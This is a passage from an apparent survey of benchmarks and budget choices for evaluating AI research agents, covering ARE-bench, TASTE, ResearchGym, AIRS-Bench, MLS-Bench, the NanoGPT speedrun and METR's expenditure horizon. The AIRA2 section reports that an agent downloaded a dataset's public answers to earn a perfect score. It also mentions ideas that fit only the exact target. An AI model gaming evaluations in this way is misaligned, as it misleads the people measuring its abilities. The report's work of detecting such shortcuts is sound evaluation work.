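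Longer runs show how poor decisions can build on one another. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of a single research programme, an agent became cautious after its first bold idea failed. The caution reinforced itself, and the researchers judged that the agent would not have escaped it without outside prompting. Kirgis and colleagues also found that agents working on open questions could not backtrack from failing approaches. The opposite mistake is also common, and *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes agents that change direction after a few failures without finding out what caused them. Evaluators therefore have to judge whether each decision made sense given the evidence the agent had at the time, rather than only count abandoned ideas.

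### Continuing an unfinished project

In most of these tasks the agent starts from scratch, so it has few earlier decisions to respect. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead built the 75 tasks in *ARE-bench* from researchers' unfinished projects. They collected sessions in which the researchers had worked with agents, cut each session at a real request, and restored the files as they were at that moment, including failed attempts and outdated versions. The agent receives the request, a summary of earlier requests that still apply, and a description of the computer it is working on. It succeeds only if it passes every item on a hidden checklist, which has about 16 items on average.

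In one task, the agent has to fix the training of a model that matches photographs to three-dimensional scans, while keeping to the method in a paper stored with the project. Part of the model's loss is stuck at zero, and each training step takes 28 seconds. In two separate runs, training resumed with a nonzero loss. One run passed all 20 checklist items, but the other passed only 16 because the agent had changed the method in several places.

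For example, the second run replaced a distance in the loss formula with its square but kept the old cut-off values. The formula should push non-matching items apart until their distance reaches 1.4. A pair at a distance of 1.2 is still too close, but the square of 1.2 is 1.44, so the altered formula treats the pair as far enough apart. A test that checked only whether training had resumed would have passed both runs. Lin and colleagues did not measure whether the changes made the finished model less accurate, so their results show only that the runs did not follow the method faithfully.

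They also scored the same work twice, using different parts of the checklist. When they checked the work only against the request and general professional standards, three models each passed about 69 percent of tasks. When they added requirements from the project's history and files, the pass rates fell to 40.0 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 31.6 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash and 28.4 percent for Kimi-K3. The strongest model in the benchmark, GPT-6.1-Sol, passed the full checklist on 66.2 percent of tasks.

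Adding items to an all-or-nothing checklist can never raise the score, so the fall does not by itself prove that respecting earlier decisions is harder than other work. An agent with an independent 97 percent chance of passing each item would pass a list of 8 items 78 percent of the time and a list of 16 only 61 percent. The difference between the models is better evidence. All three had almost the same score before the same items were added, yet one lost 29 percentage points and another 41. The extra items therefore measure something that the first set missed.

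The benchmark also scores each stage of research separately. On average, the seven models tested passed 86 percent of tasks on preparing data and software, 71 percent on code, 59 percent on experimental design and 57 percent on running and diagnosing experiments. The number of checklist items per task also affects these scores, and it ranges from about two for the data stage to between six and seven for the design stage. But the code stage has more items per task than the running stage and still has a higher score, so checklist length does not explain the difference between those two. Managing experiments seems to be harder for these models than writing code.

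Two features of the set-up limit what the benchmark shows about working within a project. The agent receives a summary of the earlier requests, so it has to apply those decisions but does not have to remember them. It also completes only one step, so the benchmark does not test the agent's own later decisions. The scores also depend on a language model's reading of the checklist. When Lin and colleagues compared two other models as judges, the two models agreed on 93 percent of items, but one was noticeably stricter.

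### Judging proposals without carrying them out

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) is a different benchmark from TasteVal and involves no experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. They used Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

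At first, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to identify several causes of disagreement. Sometimes a researcher had misread the proposal. More often, two researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work, or gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality.

To get more reliable answers, they kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time. Agreement on typical proposals would probably be much lower, because these pairs were selected for a clear preference.

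The best model, Fable 5, reached 60 percent, and the others did no better than chance. Random guessing on 92 independent pairs would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5's result is only about two standard deviations above 50 percent. The pairs are also not fully independent, because some proposals appear in up to ten of them.

Some of the failures may come from the test format. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

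Even a perfect score on TASTE would be weak evidence of a model's ability to carry out the proposals, because the model never writes code, gets an unexpected result or decides whether to repeat a run. The correct answers are also only researchers' opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. A model could match them exactly and share the researchers' mistakes.

Those mistakes can be large. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out ideas from either other experts or a language model. Earlier studies had found that reviewers judged models' ideas more novel in some settings. After execution, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, including for novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures. Models have improved greatly since then, but the experiment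 still shows that reviewers can rate a proposal highly and then rate it lower once it has been carried out.

Weak results on TASTE are equally poor evidence that a model cannot do research. Opus 5 did no better than chance on TASTE but roughly matched the best human experts on TasteVal. The tests differ in both subject and the behaviour they measure, so the results do not show which difference matters more. But they do suggest that "research taste" covers several abilities that evaluators should measure separately.

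Choosing a problem is the hardest behaviour to test. TASTE covers it in part, because researchers consider a problem's importance when they compare proposals, and a few tasks in ARE-bench involve proposing research questions. But most bounded tasks fix the research question before the agent starts. A direct test would let the agent choose a problem and carry out the work, then check whether anyone found the answer useful. That could take years, and the task would no longer be bounded.

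### Which tasks separate which behaviours

In the table below, "separate" means that a task, or part of its scoring, focuses on the behaviour. "Mixed" means that the behaviour can affect the score together with others, so evaluators would need the logs or further experiments to tell them apart. "Constant" means that the evaluators supply the same skill to every agent. "Absent" means that the task gives little or no evidence about the behaviour.

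| Behaviour | One agent working towards a score (MLE-bench, RE-Bench) | Separate researcher and coder (TasteVal) | Choosing before results exist (rTaste) | Small tasks about one situation (Wang and colleagues) | Continuing a project (ARE-bench) | Comparing proposals (TASTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Mixed | Constant | Absent | Separate | Separate | Absent |
| Tuning against a metric | Mixed | Mixed | Absent | Absent | Mixed | Absent |
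| Choosing experiments | Mixed | Mixed | Separate | Mixed | Mixed | Absent |
| Interpreting noisy results | Mixed | Mixed | Absent | Separate | Mixed | Absent |
| Judging proposals | Absent | Absent | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Separate |
| Picking problems | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Respecting earlier decisions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Separate | Separate | Absent |
| Abandoning a failing approach | Mixed | Mixed | Absent | Separate | Mixed | Absent |

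## Where realistic tasks come from

Most realistic tasks come from published papers, public contests, requests from real users, or problems that evaluators write from scratch. A few come from unpublished papers or researchers' unfinished projects. Each source has a drawback. A published paper supplies a real research question and an expert's answer, but that answer may already be in the agent's training data. A newly written problem avoids this, but evaluators have to design it, test it and pay experts to attempt it.

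| Source | Realism | Cost to evaluators | Risk of contamination | Room above expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | High, since researchers chose the question | Moderate: data, code and a human result exist but need cleaning up | High, and rising as new models train on newer text | Varies, because some published results are easy to beat |
| Public contests | High for improving a score, low for other kinds of research | Low: rules, scorer and human results exist | High, since entrants often publish their solutions | Large for a contest on speed, small for a ranking of past entrants |
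| User requests | High for work that people already give to AI | Moderate: they require a product, its users' consent and a way of grading | Low for the request, higher for the papers that answer it | Often unknown, because requests come without an expert's attempt |
| Written from scratch | Depends on the writer | High | Low while the tasks stay private | As much as the writer builds in |

### Removing the method from a paper

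ResearchGym, the benchmark that withholds the methods of published papers, came out in February 2026. Garikaparthi and colleagues built it in six steps:

1. They collected 1,387 papers that four leading conferences had singled out in 2025 for talks or special mention.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted facts about each paper, such as how much GPU memory it needed. Filters then removed papers without experiments, public code or public data, and those too demanding for a modest GPU, leaving 90.
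3. The researchers assessed these 90 by hand and kept five. Each had an objective score, scope for new ideas and experiments short enough to run.
4. They removed the authors' method from the code but kept the data, the older methods that the paper had compared itself with, and the grader.
5. They temporarily put the method back to check that it still gave roughly the published scores. They also checked that the stripped code ran and contained no hints.
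6. They wrote instructions that included the paper's results table, with blanks for the agent's method.

The five tasks cover processing materials-science text, matching images with captions, explaining predictions about time series, learning new categories without forgetting old ones, and reusing past experience in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). They contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which test a method on another dataset or in another setting. The agent could search only web pages from before October 2024, and the researchers blocked 160 addresses related to the papers.

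The GPT-5 agent attempted each task three times, with one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. Giving the best attempt on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results. The agent beat the strongest older method on a task's main sub-task in one of 15 runs, and completed 26.5 percent of all sub-tasks on average.

That one success, on explaining time series, was mixed. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5 percent improvement over the strongest older method, but this is the average of a 31 percent gain on one measure and an 8 percent loss on another.

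Results also varied greatly between runs. On the task of learning new categories, the agent's accuracy averaged 31 percent with a standard deviation of 37 points. Its best run reached 80.4 percent, still below the 86.8 percent of the older method whose code it had been given. The withheld method scored only slightly higher, at 88.0 percent. Gaps this small are common in published research, and they make a task hard to use for comparing agents, since most runs score below the older method and few score between the two.

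Removing the method is supposed to test whether an agent can find a good idea, but the GPT-5 agent often failed for other reasons, and carrying out an idea seems to have been a bigger obstacle for it than finding one. In a few extra runs, the researchers told it the main idea of the withheld method, and it still did not beat the older methods. On the reinforcement-learning task, it correctly planned to train a model that would generate extra experience to learn from, but the model never generated any. The agent's average return, the measure of success on this task, was 71, compared with about 4,100 for the published method.

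Other agents did better but were still unreliable. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 63 percent of sub-tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, completed 43 percent. All these models date from 2025, so their scores are poor evidence of how well current agents perform.

The benchmark's protection against contamination also weakens with time. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 because the models available then had probably not been trained on them. A newer model may have been trained on all five, and blocking web addresses doesn't prevent that. Evaluators who use this method therefore need to keep replacing the papers. *FIRE-Bench*, which hides a paper's findings instead of its method, comes with 60 further papers that its makers had not yet used.

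### Papers without any starting code

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives agents even less to start from. They receive a problem, a dataset and a measure of success, but no starting code and no information about the best published method or its score. The researchers, mostly at Meta, found candidates on public leaderboards, built about 100 tasks and kept 20, which come from 17 papers. The tasks include answering questions, generating code, forecasting time series and predicting the properties of molecules. An agent has 24 hours on one GPU, and the researchers ran each agent at least ten times per task.

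In the first tests, agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks in at least one run. Fewer than 60 percent of submissions were valid, so the tests partly measured whether an agent could produce a working program in the required format.

The top agent in the first tests averaged 0.40 on the benchmark's scale, where 0 is the worst result that any agent obtained and 1 is the best published result. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) has since reported a score of 0.684 with a newer model, and 0.729 when the model also used small pilot experiments to help compare 15 candidate solutions before choosing one to run in full.

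In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents that beat the published result on 11 of the 20 tasks. The agents used eight GPUs for about 72 hours, 24 times as many GPU hours as the original set-up. But when the researchers read the agents' code, they judged only six of the 11 results clean. On a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the dataset's public answers and used them to get a perfect score, when the published best was 0.78. Five of the six clean results were on molecules or time series, where the agents trained their models from scratch.

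The best published result on a task can also be weak. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the published accuracy of 90.5 percent came from ordinary fine-tuning of a single model. An agent combined two models and reached 93.1 percent. On another task, forecasting ride-sharing demand, the published result came from a general forecasting model that nobody had fine-tuned on that dataset. Beating such results takes competent engineering, but it isn't evidence that an agent surpasses the best researchers, who may never have worked on those datasets.

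### Improving one part of the code

An agent that starts without code can succeed through a better idea, a larger model or more careful tuning, and its score does not show which. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to isolate the effect of the idea. Each of its 140 tasks gives the agent a complete system but lets it edit only one part, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training). The agent also sees the full code of at least three strong human methods, and its own method must work in at least three settings.

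Agents can find shortcuts if the part of a task they can edit is too large, but a good new method may not fit if it is too small. Lyu and colleagues made this part just large enough to hold every established strong method. They rebuilt each of those methods inside it and rejected the task if they could not reproduce the published results. When they shrank an experiment to save computing, they required the known methods to keep the same ranking. They also limited the size of the submitted model, because without the limit some agents beat the human methods just by using a bigger model.

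This design reduces contamination without hiding the literature. The strongest method that the researchers could reproduce is already a baseline, so an agent that recalls it gains no advantage over the baseline. A newer model could still have been trained on a method published after the task was built, so the baselines need updating.

The human methods averaged 42.6 points and the best agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0. The best human method on any single measure usually scores 50, but the human average is lower because different methods do best on different measures. Opus 4.6 beat the human average in two of the 12 research areas, optimization and theory (50.1 against 41.3) and robotics (45.6 against 41.7). Experts who examined the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown.

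The same model, Opus 4.6, passed 97 percent of attempts on RE-Bench. The two benchmarks use different standards, and MLS-Bench allowed only three test runs per task, but the contrast suggests that tasks built around strong published methods can stay difficult after an engineering test has become too easy. The MLS-Bench tasks lose some realism because working researchers can usually change the data, the training time and the rest of the code. A full run of MLS-Bench takes about 705 hours on an H100, or roughly five hours per task, and a 30-task version takes 99 hours.

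### A public contest: the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text in the shortest time, all using eight H100 GPUs. The contest began with a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A separate track uses a larger model and a target loss of 2.92. Anyone who sets a record publishes their changes to the training code along with a description.

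METR studied the main track's history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a speed-up of about 31 times. With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher sorted the records by how deep the idea was:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer, later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 |
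| Deep | A new idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | Giving each layer extra information about pairs of tokens |
| Moderate | A change that requires expert knowledge | Increasing the amount of text per training step in three phases |
| Shallow | A new setting or a routine change of software | Upgrading the PyTorch programming library |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. Because successive speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5 (31 / 21).

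The researcher also recorded where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and inventions made during the contest 1.6 times. But inventions became more common as the contest went on, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones.

The starting point therefore affects what the speedrun tests. An agent that starts from the 45-minute code can make most of the progress by applying published techniques, and it may be able to recall the later records from its training data. Starting from the latest record requires more original work because those solutions are already in the code, though the agent may still draw on relevant ideas from the wider literature.

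Four of the records name an AI agent alongside a human contributor. METR judged the ideas in all four to be shallow or moderate, and imported or adapted. It did not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four cases are very few and recent human records look similar. One of the agents, Station, found that the program was ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. The public history does not show how much guidance the agents had, how much computing they used or how often they failed. It also omits people's failed attempts, so it understates the work behind each record.

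People have worked hard on the speedrun for almost two years, so setting a new record is a demanding standard for an agent. The speedrun also has no fixed best time, although further gains become harder to find. Finished Kaggle contests leave less room for improvement, because an agent can do no better than first place. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent already placed above about 83 percent of entrants, on average, in 30 of the MLE-bench competitions.

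### Requests from users

User requests show what people want help with, while papers and contests contain problems that researchers chose to publish or organizers chose to set. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) draws on requests to Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's public research assistant, with users' consent. It has more than 2,400 problems in 11 benchmarks, covering literature searches, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. Agents search a standard collection of papers with a cut-off date, so differences in scores are less likely to come from better search tools or newly published answers.

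Only the literature tasks, about a third of the problems in the test set, draw on user requests. The other tasks came from existing benchmarks or from the researchers themselves. None of the 80 test problems that ask for a complete project, from planning to a written report, came from users. This may be a general limit of user requests, because people tend to ask an assistant for things they expect it to do well. Their requests are therefore a better sample of current use than of research as a whole.

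Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents. The best, their own Asta v0, scored 53.0 percent overall, and a general-purpose agent running GPT-5 came next with 44.0. Agents were fairly good at answering questions about the literature, but none scored above 34 percent on data analysis. On complete projects, the best agents carried out about 70 percent of the steps, yet no agent finished every step in more than about 5 percent of projects. The two figures fit together. If a project has ten steps and an agent has an independent 70 percent chance of completing each, it completes all ten with probability

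$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

A benchmark that reported only the steps would have made these agents look much closer to doing research alone than they were. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably score higher.

### Writing problems from scratch

A new problem has no published solution, and its writer can choose the difficulty. The main drawback is the amount of work. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark project, reports that 376 people proposed, wrote or reviewed tasks for the first version of its science benchmark, which has only 70 tasks. The best agent, which ran Opus 5, solved 30.0 percent of them.

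Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all eight TasteVal tasks themselves. For each task, they reviewed trial runs by agents, had people and AI systems try to break it, and had a person attempt it by hand. They keep the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders have to rely on the researchers' description of what the tasks contain and how realistic they are.

### Six criteria for a task

Jaffe and Sherburn required each task to meet five criteria and the whole set to meet a sixth. These criteria work well as a checklist for tasks from any source.

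| Criterion | What to check | Sources that tend to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | No solution is online, and copying the solution to a similar problem does not earn a high score | Papers and contests, because their solutions are public |
| Saturation-resistant | The best possible score is far above what experts reach | Finished contests that rank entrants, and requests with one correct answer |
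| Realistic | The work is representative of AI research at the leading companies | Papers on old public datasets, contests with unusually clean data, and requests for routine help |
| Continuous | The score can rise by small amounts and is not just pass or fail | User requests, which often have a right answer or need a judge |
| Non-trivial expert scores | An expert can far exceed a naive solution within 40 hours of computing on one H100 | Papers whose methods took months to develop or need many GPUs |
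| Diverse | The tasks together cover a wide range of research topics | A single contest, or a small set written by a few people |

The invented task of lowering a small model's loss in one day does well on most of these criteria but fails the first. Much of the speedrun's public code addresses nearly the same problem, so an agent could score highly by copying it. Changing the data or limiting what the agent may edit might help, but evaluators would have to test the public solutions on the new version to find out.

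Some of the criteria also conflict. A continuous score with quick feedback makes a task easier to run but less realistic, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their use of such tasks may overstate progress towards automating research.

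## Setting limits on compute, time and freedom

After choosing a task, the designer has to decide how much compute and time the agent may use and how much it may change. These limits affect both the agent's behavior and its score, and on some tasks they determine whether agents or people perform better.

### Six kinds of limit

A limit on clock time covers everything from the first instruction to the final submission. Short limits favour agents, which can read a folder of code in minutes, but these limits also penalize long thought. On the invented training task, an agent that thinks for 20 minutes after each 40-minute run completes 24 runs in a day, instead of the 36 it could complete without pausing.

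A limit on experimental compute applies only to the experiments, not to the agent's reading or analysis. Jaffe and Sherburn allow 40 hours of active GPU use within 120 hours of elapsed time, so an agent can leave the GPU idle for 80 hours while it reads papers or studies its results. Under such a limit, choosing good experiments matters more than working fast. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which agents try to improve AI models, counts several kinds of work against one budget. The agent sees how much of the budget each step uses and how much remains, and must decide how to divide it among generating data, training models and testing them.

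The money spent on the model covers the tokens it reads and writes, so a low cap, such as the $10 per attempt in ResearchGym, leaves the agent less room to reason about each result or reread its logs. Jaffe and Sherburn set no spending cap, so their agents can keep reasoning until the time limit.

Evaluators can also limit attempts, meaning either fresh starts on the whole task or scored experiments within one run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gave agents a computing budget and 40 counted experiments per run. In 95 runs, the agents used all 40 experiments but less than a quarter of the computing budget, because they had chosen methods that needed little compute. Runs that used more of the budget tended to score higher, even with the same agent and model (rank correlation 0.55). This does not show that more compute would have helped the runs that used little, since an agent may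 use more because its search is already going well.

The starting code determines which problems are left to solve. An agent given no code has to build a working program first, while one given good code may find that the easy improvements have already been made. METR first started agents on the NanoGPT speedrun from the 12th record, but some had memorized later records, so it moved the start to the 78th.

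The last limit is on which files the agent may change. In METR's version of the speedrun, agents could edit the model and the training loop but not the programs that measured time and computed the loss. Narrower permissions make it easier to tell what caused an improvement, but they can also prevent the agent from trying good ideas. For example, an agent that may edit only a settings file can only tune the values in it.

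### How the time limit reversed the verdict on RE-Bench

In METR's 2024 experiments on RE-Bench, whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time limit. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours, and at 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped most at the start, but they gained less from additional time than the experts did.

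The 32 hours were not one long session. METR divided long budgets into separate attempts and counted the best result, a method known as best-of-k scoring. An expert's 32 hours meant the best of four eight-hour attempts, while an agent could divide the same time into many more, some as short as 30 minutes. If $F(s)$ is the probability that one attempt scores $s$ or less, and the attempts are independent, the probability that the best of $k$ attempts scores $s$ or less is

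$$F_k(s) = F(s)^k$$

Suppose an agent scores 0.2 in half of its attempts, 0.4 in 40 percent and 0.9 in the remaining 10 percent. Its average score is 0.35, but if it gets eight attempts, its best score averages 0.68, and it has a 57 percent chance of reaching 0.9 at least once. An agent that always scores 0.5 would therefore rank higher on average when each gets one attempt, but lower when each is scored on the best of eight. Best-of-k scores can support claims about what an agent can achieve with retries, but not about how reliable it is.

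It also assumes that someone can tell which attempt was best. That is easy when a program reports the true score, but harder when the agent sees only a noisy substitute. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested this on Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, using the open-weight model GLM 5.2. One set-up repeatedly started from scratch for 24 hours, then submitted the attempt that scored best on the agent's own validation data. It finished 6.8 percentile points lower on the human leaderboard than if it had submitted its true best attempt. A single 24-hour session lost only 1.9 points and won more medals. Splitting the time into short attempts had helped the agents of 2024, but it was the worse choice here.

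Newer models generally make better use of long budgets. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, 21 percent of GPT-5's runs improved the test score of their chosen submission after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43 percent of Fable 5.1's. Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 over the full 40 GPU hours, so the experts' advantage at long budgets has disappeared on at least some research tasks. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

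Extra time brings diminishing returns. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that a GPT-5 agent tested on ResearchGym typically stopped improving after about nine hours. It then used much of its compute on retries, debugging and experiments similar to earlier ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues entered agents in Kaggle competitions. With Google's Gemini 3.1 and eight GPUs, the agents' average percentile rose from 71.7 at three hours to 81.5 at 24 hours, but only to 83.1 at 72 hours. Part of this flattening may come from the percentile scale, because gains near the top of a leaderboard are harder to make.

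### Score as a function of spending

A test with one budget measures a single point on the curve of score against spending. Let $s_A(x)$ be the score an agent reaches after spending $x$, and $s_H(x)$ the score people reach. Spending can be measured in hours, GPU hours or money. Money is the most useful unit for a company choosing between agents and staff, because it can combine salaries, model use and experiments in one total.

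An evaluator can compare two such curves at the same spending or at the same score. METR fixed the score when it compared how long people with Fable 5 and people with Opus 4.6 took to reach it. The choice can greatly change how fast models appear to improve. The leading models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests have doubled their performance about every 3.0 months since December 2025, measured by the compute needed to reach a given score. The doubling time is 14.6 months when measured by final score, with no sign of acceleration. Both results can be true because a curve that has almost flattened takes a long time to rise a little, so a model that scores slightly higher than an expert late in a run may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

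To measure how scores change with the time allowed, evaluators would ideally run separate attempts for each time budget and tell people and agents their budget at the start. A score taken two hours into an eight-hour attempt is not the same as the result of a two-hour attempt, since somebody with eight hours may reasonably spend the first two preparing. Separate attempts are expensive, so evaluators often record scores at several times during one run instead.

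### The expenditure horizon

The crossing point of these curves is the expenditure horizon, which METR introduced in July 2026. If they cross more than once, it is the highest budget at which the agent still keeps up with people:

$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

A hypothetical agent speeds up a training program by $0.02\sqrt{x}$ percent after spending $x$ dollars. People speed it up by 1 percent for every $2,500 they spend.

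| Spending | Agent's speed-up | People's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| $625 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 2% | 4% |

The curves cross at $2,500, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. But a company should probably stop using the agent after $625, because each further dollar would buy a larger speed-up from people. By then the agent has produced a 0.5 percent speed-up, which would have cost $1,250 in human labour, so the company has saved $625. This calculation assumes that the agent's changes do not make the next improvement harder for people to find.

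The measure has no finite value if agents outperform people at every budget. It is also unstable when the curves are nearly parallel, because a small error in either curve can move the crossing point a long way.

METR first applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun. To estimate the human curve, it interviewed two prolific contributors and had Opus 4.6 judge the effort behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per 1 percent of speed-up. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The true cost could be much higher. One contributor also described spending about 500 hours a year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR did not count.

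For the agents' curves, METR tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments on 32 GPUs. METR then remeasured every claimed improvement. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent.

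The estimated horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The two models even change order at the lowest cost. The middle row is METR's main estimate, but human effort is so uncertain that the horizons are better read as order-of-magnitude estimates than as exact prices.

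The horizons may also overstate the agents' abilities. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the two models' ideas were good enough to adopt, but these accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other ideas were tricks that worked only for this exact loss target. On the other hand, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thought its scaffold used them inefficiently. But METR did not expect a cheaper scaffold to change the horizons much, because the agents' curves were already rising slowly.

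The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that these results come from an earlier generation of models, without Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in Prime Intellect's experiments, so the horizons of current models could be considerably longer. The Decoder also notes that METR measured agents working alone, although researchers usually use AI as a tool, and a person with an agent might score above both curves.

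### More GPUs or more hours

A budget of 24 GPU hours can mean one GPU for a day or 24 GPUs for an hour. On the invented task, one GPU allows 36 runs in sequence, and the agent can learn from each before choosing the next. With 36 GPUs, the same runs take 40 minutes, but the agent has to choose them all before seeing any results. Jaffe and Sherburn measure only serial compute, on one GPU with one experiment at a time. Their compute multiplier of 2.3 therefore means that Opus 5.5 matched the expert in less than half the time on the same hardware. It does not show that Opus 5.5 could do so in the same time with half the hardware.

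Parallel work has advantages too, because an agent can follow several ideas without committing to one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared one GPU with eight at equal GPU hours. Eight were ahead by 3.1 percentile points after 24 GPU hours and by 7.5 after 144. The first difference is smaller than the standard error of either result, but the gap kept widening. The researchers fitted a formula for the average percentile $P$ reached by $N$ workers, each with its own GPU, after $t$ hours:

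$$P(N,t) = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973\,\log_{10}(2.631t+1)\,\log_{10}(4.854N+1)$$

For 72 GPU hours, the formula gives a score of about 63 if one worker runs for three days and 68 if eight workers run for nine hours. It describes the tested agent with Gemini 3.0 and should not be extrapolated far beyond the tested range. Because it assumes that the score approaches 100 as either workers or hours increase without limit, it can't show whether scores would level off below 100.

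The benefit came from sharing results. When the eight workers started each solution from scratch, without seeing earlier work, they reached 64.0 at 24 hours and 65.2 at 72 hours. With sharing, they reached 71.8 and 76.0. A single GPU reached 63.5 at 72 hours, so without sharing, the other seven mostly helped reach similar scores sooner.

Sharing information can also lower agents' scores. Brilliantov and colleagues ran three agents side by side on one machine, and their average percentile fell from 67.8 to 58.9 when they could send one another messages. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' workers instead exchanged scored solutions through a central program, which may explain the studies' different results, although the experiments also used different models and hardware.

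The order of work matters more when experiments are slow. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) gave agents a simulated year to test climate settings in four greenhouse compartments. Agents could start crops at different times, stop them early and measure them as they grew. Three low-cost models instead ran two batches, starting all four compartments together each time, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. They did clearly worse than a standard statistical search method that began from a grower's usual settings.

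### More thinking for each experiment

An agent may make up for part of a shortage of compute by thinking more. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on six of their tasks with Opus 5.0. They ran it at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, then in the scaffold that made it keep thinking between experiments. The compute multiplier rose with the number of tokens across the four settings.

The scaffold made Opus 5.0 about 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute as it was at ordinary maximum effort, and raised the total cost by 53 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. If it is real, it equals about 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate. With the extra thinking, Opus 5.0 performed at a level statistically indistinguishable from the newer Opus 5.5, but its total cost was 42 percent higher.

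Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how scarce or expensive GPU time is. Jaffe and Sherburn price a GPU hour at $2.50, so all 40 hours cost $100, little more than a third of the cost of an average Opus 5.5 run. At those prices, paying 53 percent more overall to use the GPU 1.38 times as efficiently loses money. A company whose experiments each occupy thousands of GPUs might accept the same trade, because tokens would be a tiny part of its bill. A benchmark that caps only GPU time will favour models that think at length, and one that caps total spending may rank the same models differently.

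### What tight limits leave out

Tight limits save a lot of money. Three passes through MLE-bench, at the usual 24 hours per attempt, take 5,400 GPU hours. A three-hour limit would cut that to 675, and evaluators could use the hours saved for more repetitions. Fixed limits also make runs easier to compare, because no agent can win simply by using more compute or time.

The drawback is that the agent has fewer decisions to make. If evaluators fix the number and size of the experiments, the agent never has to choose between ten small runs and one large one. Lyu and colleagues gave agents that choice on five language-model training tasks, letting them divide the compute of two standard test runs among experiments of different sizes. The agents had strictly more options, but they also had to do planning that the fixed schedule had made unnecessary, and their performance generally fell.

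Agents can also fail to use the resources they have. Kirgis and colleagues found that two agents writing research papers left more than half of their model budget unspent. A three-hour task also can't show whether an agent would notice on the third day that its whole approach was wrong. Claims about long projects need at least some runs with budgets large enough for an agent to waste days and still have time to recover. Evaluators who can't afford many such runs could test most agents on a short budget and a few on a long one to check whether the ranking changes.

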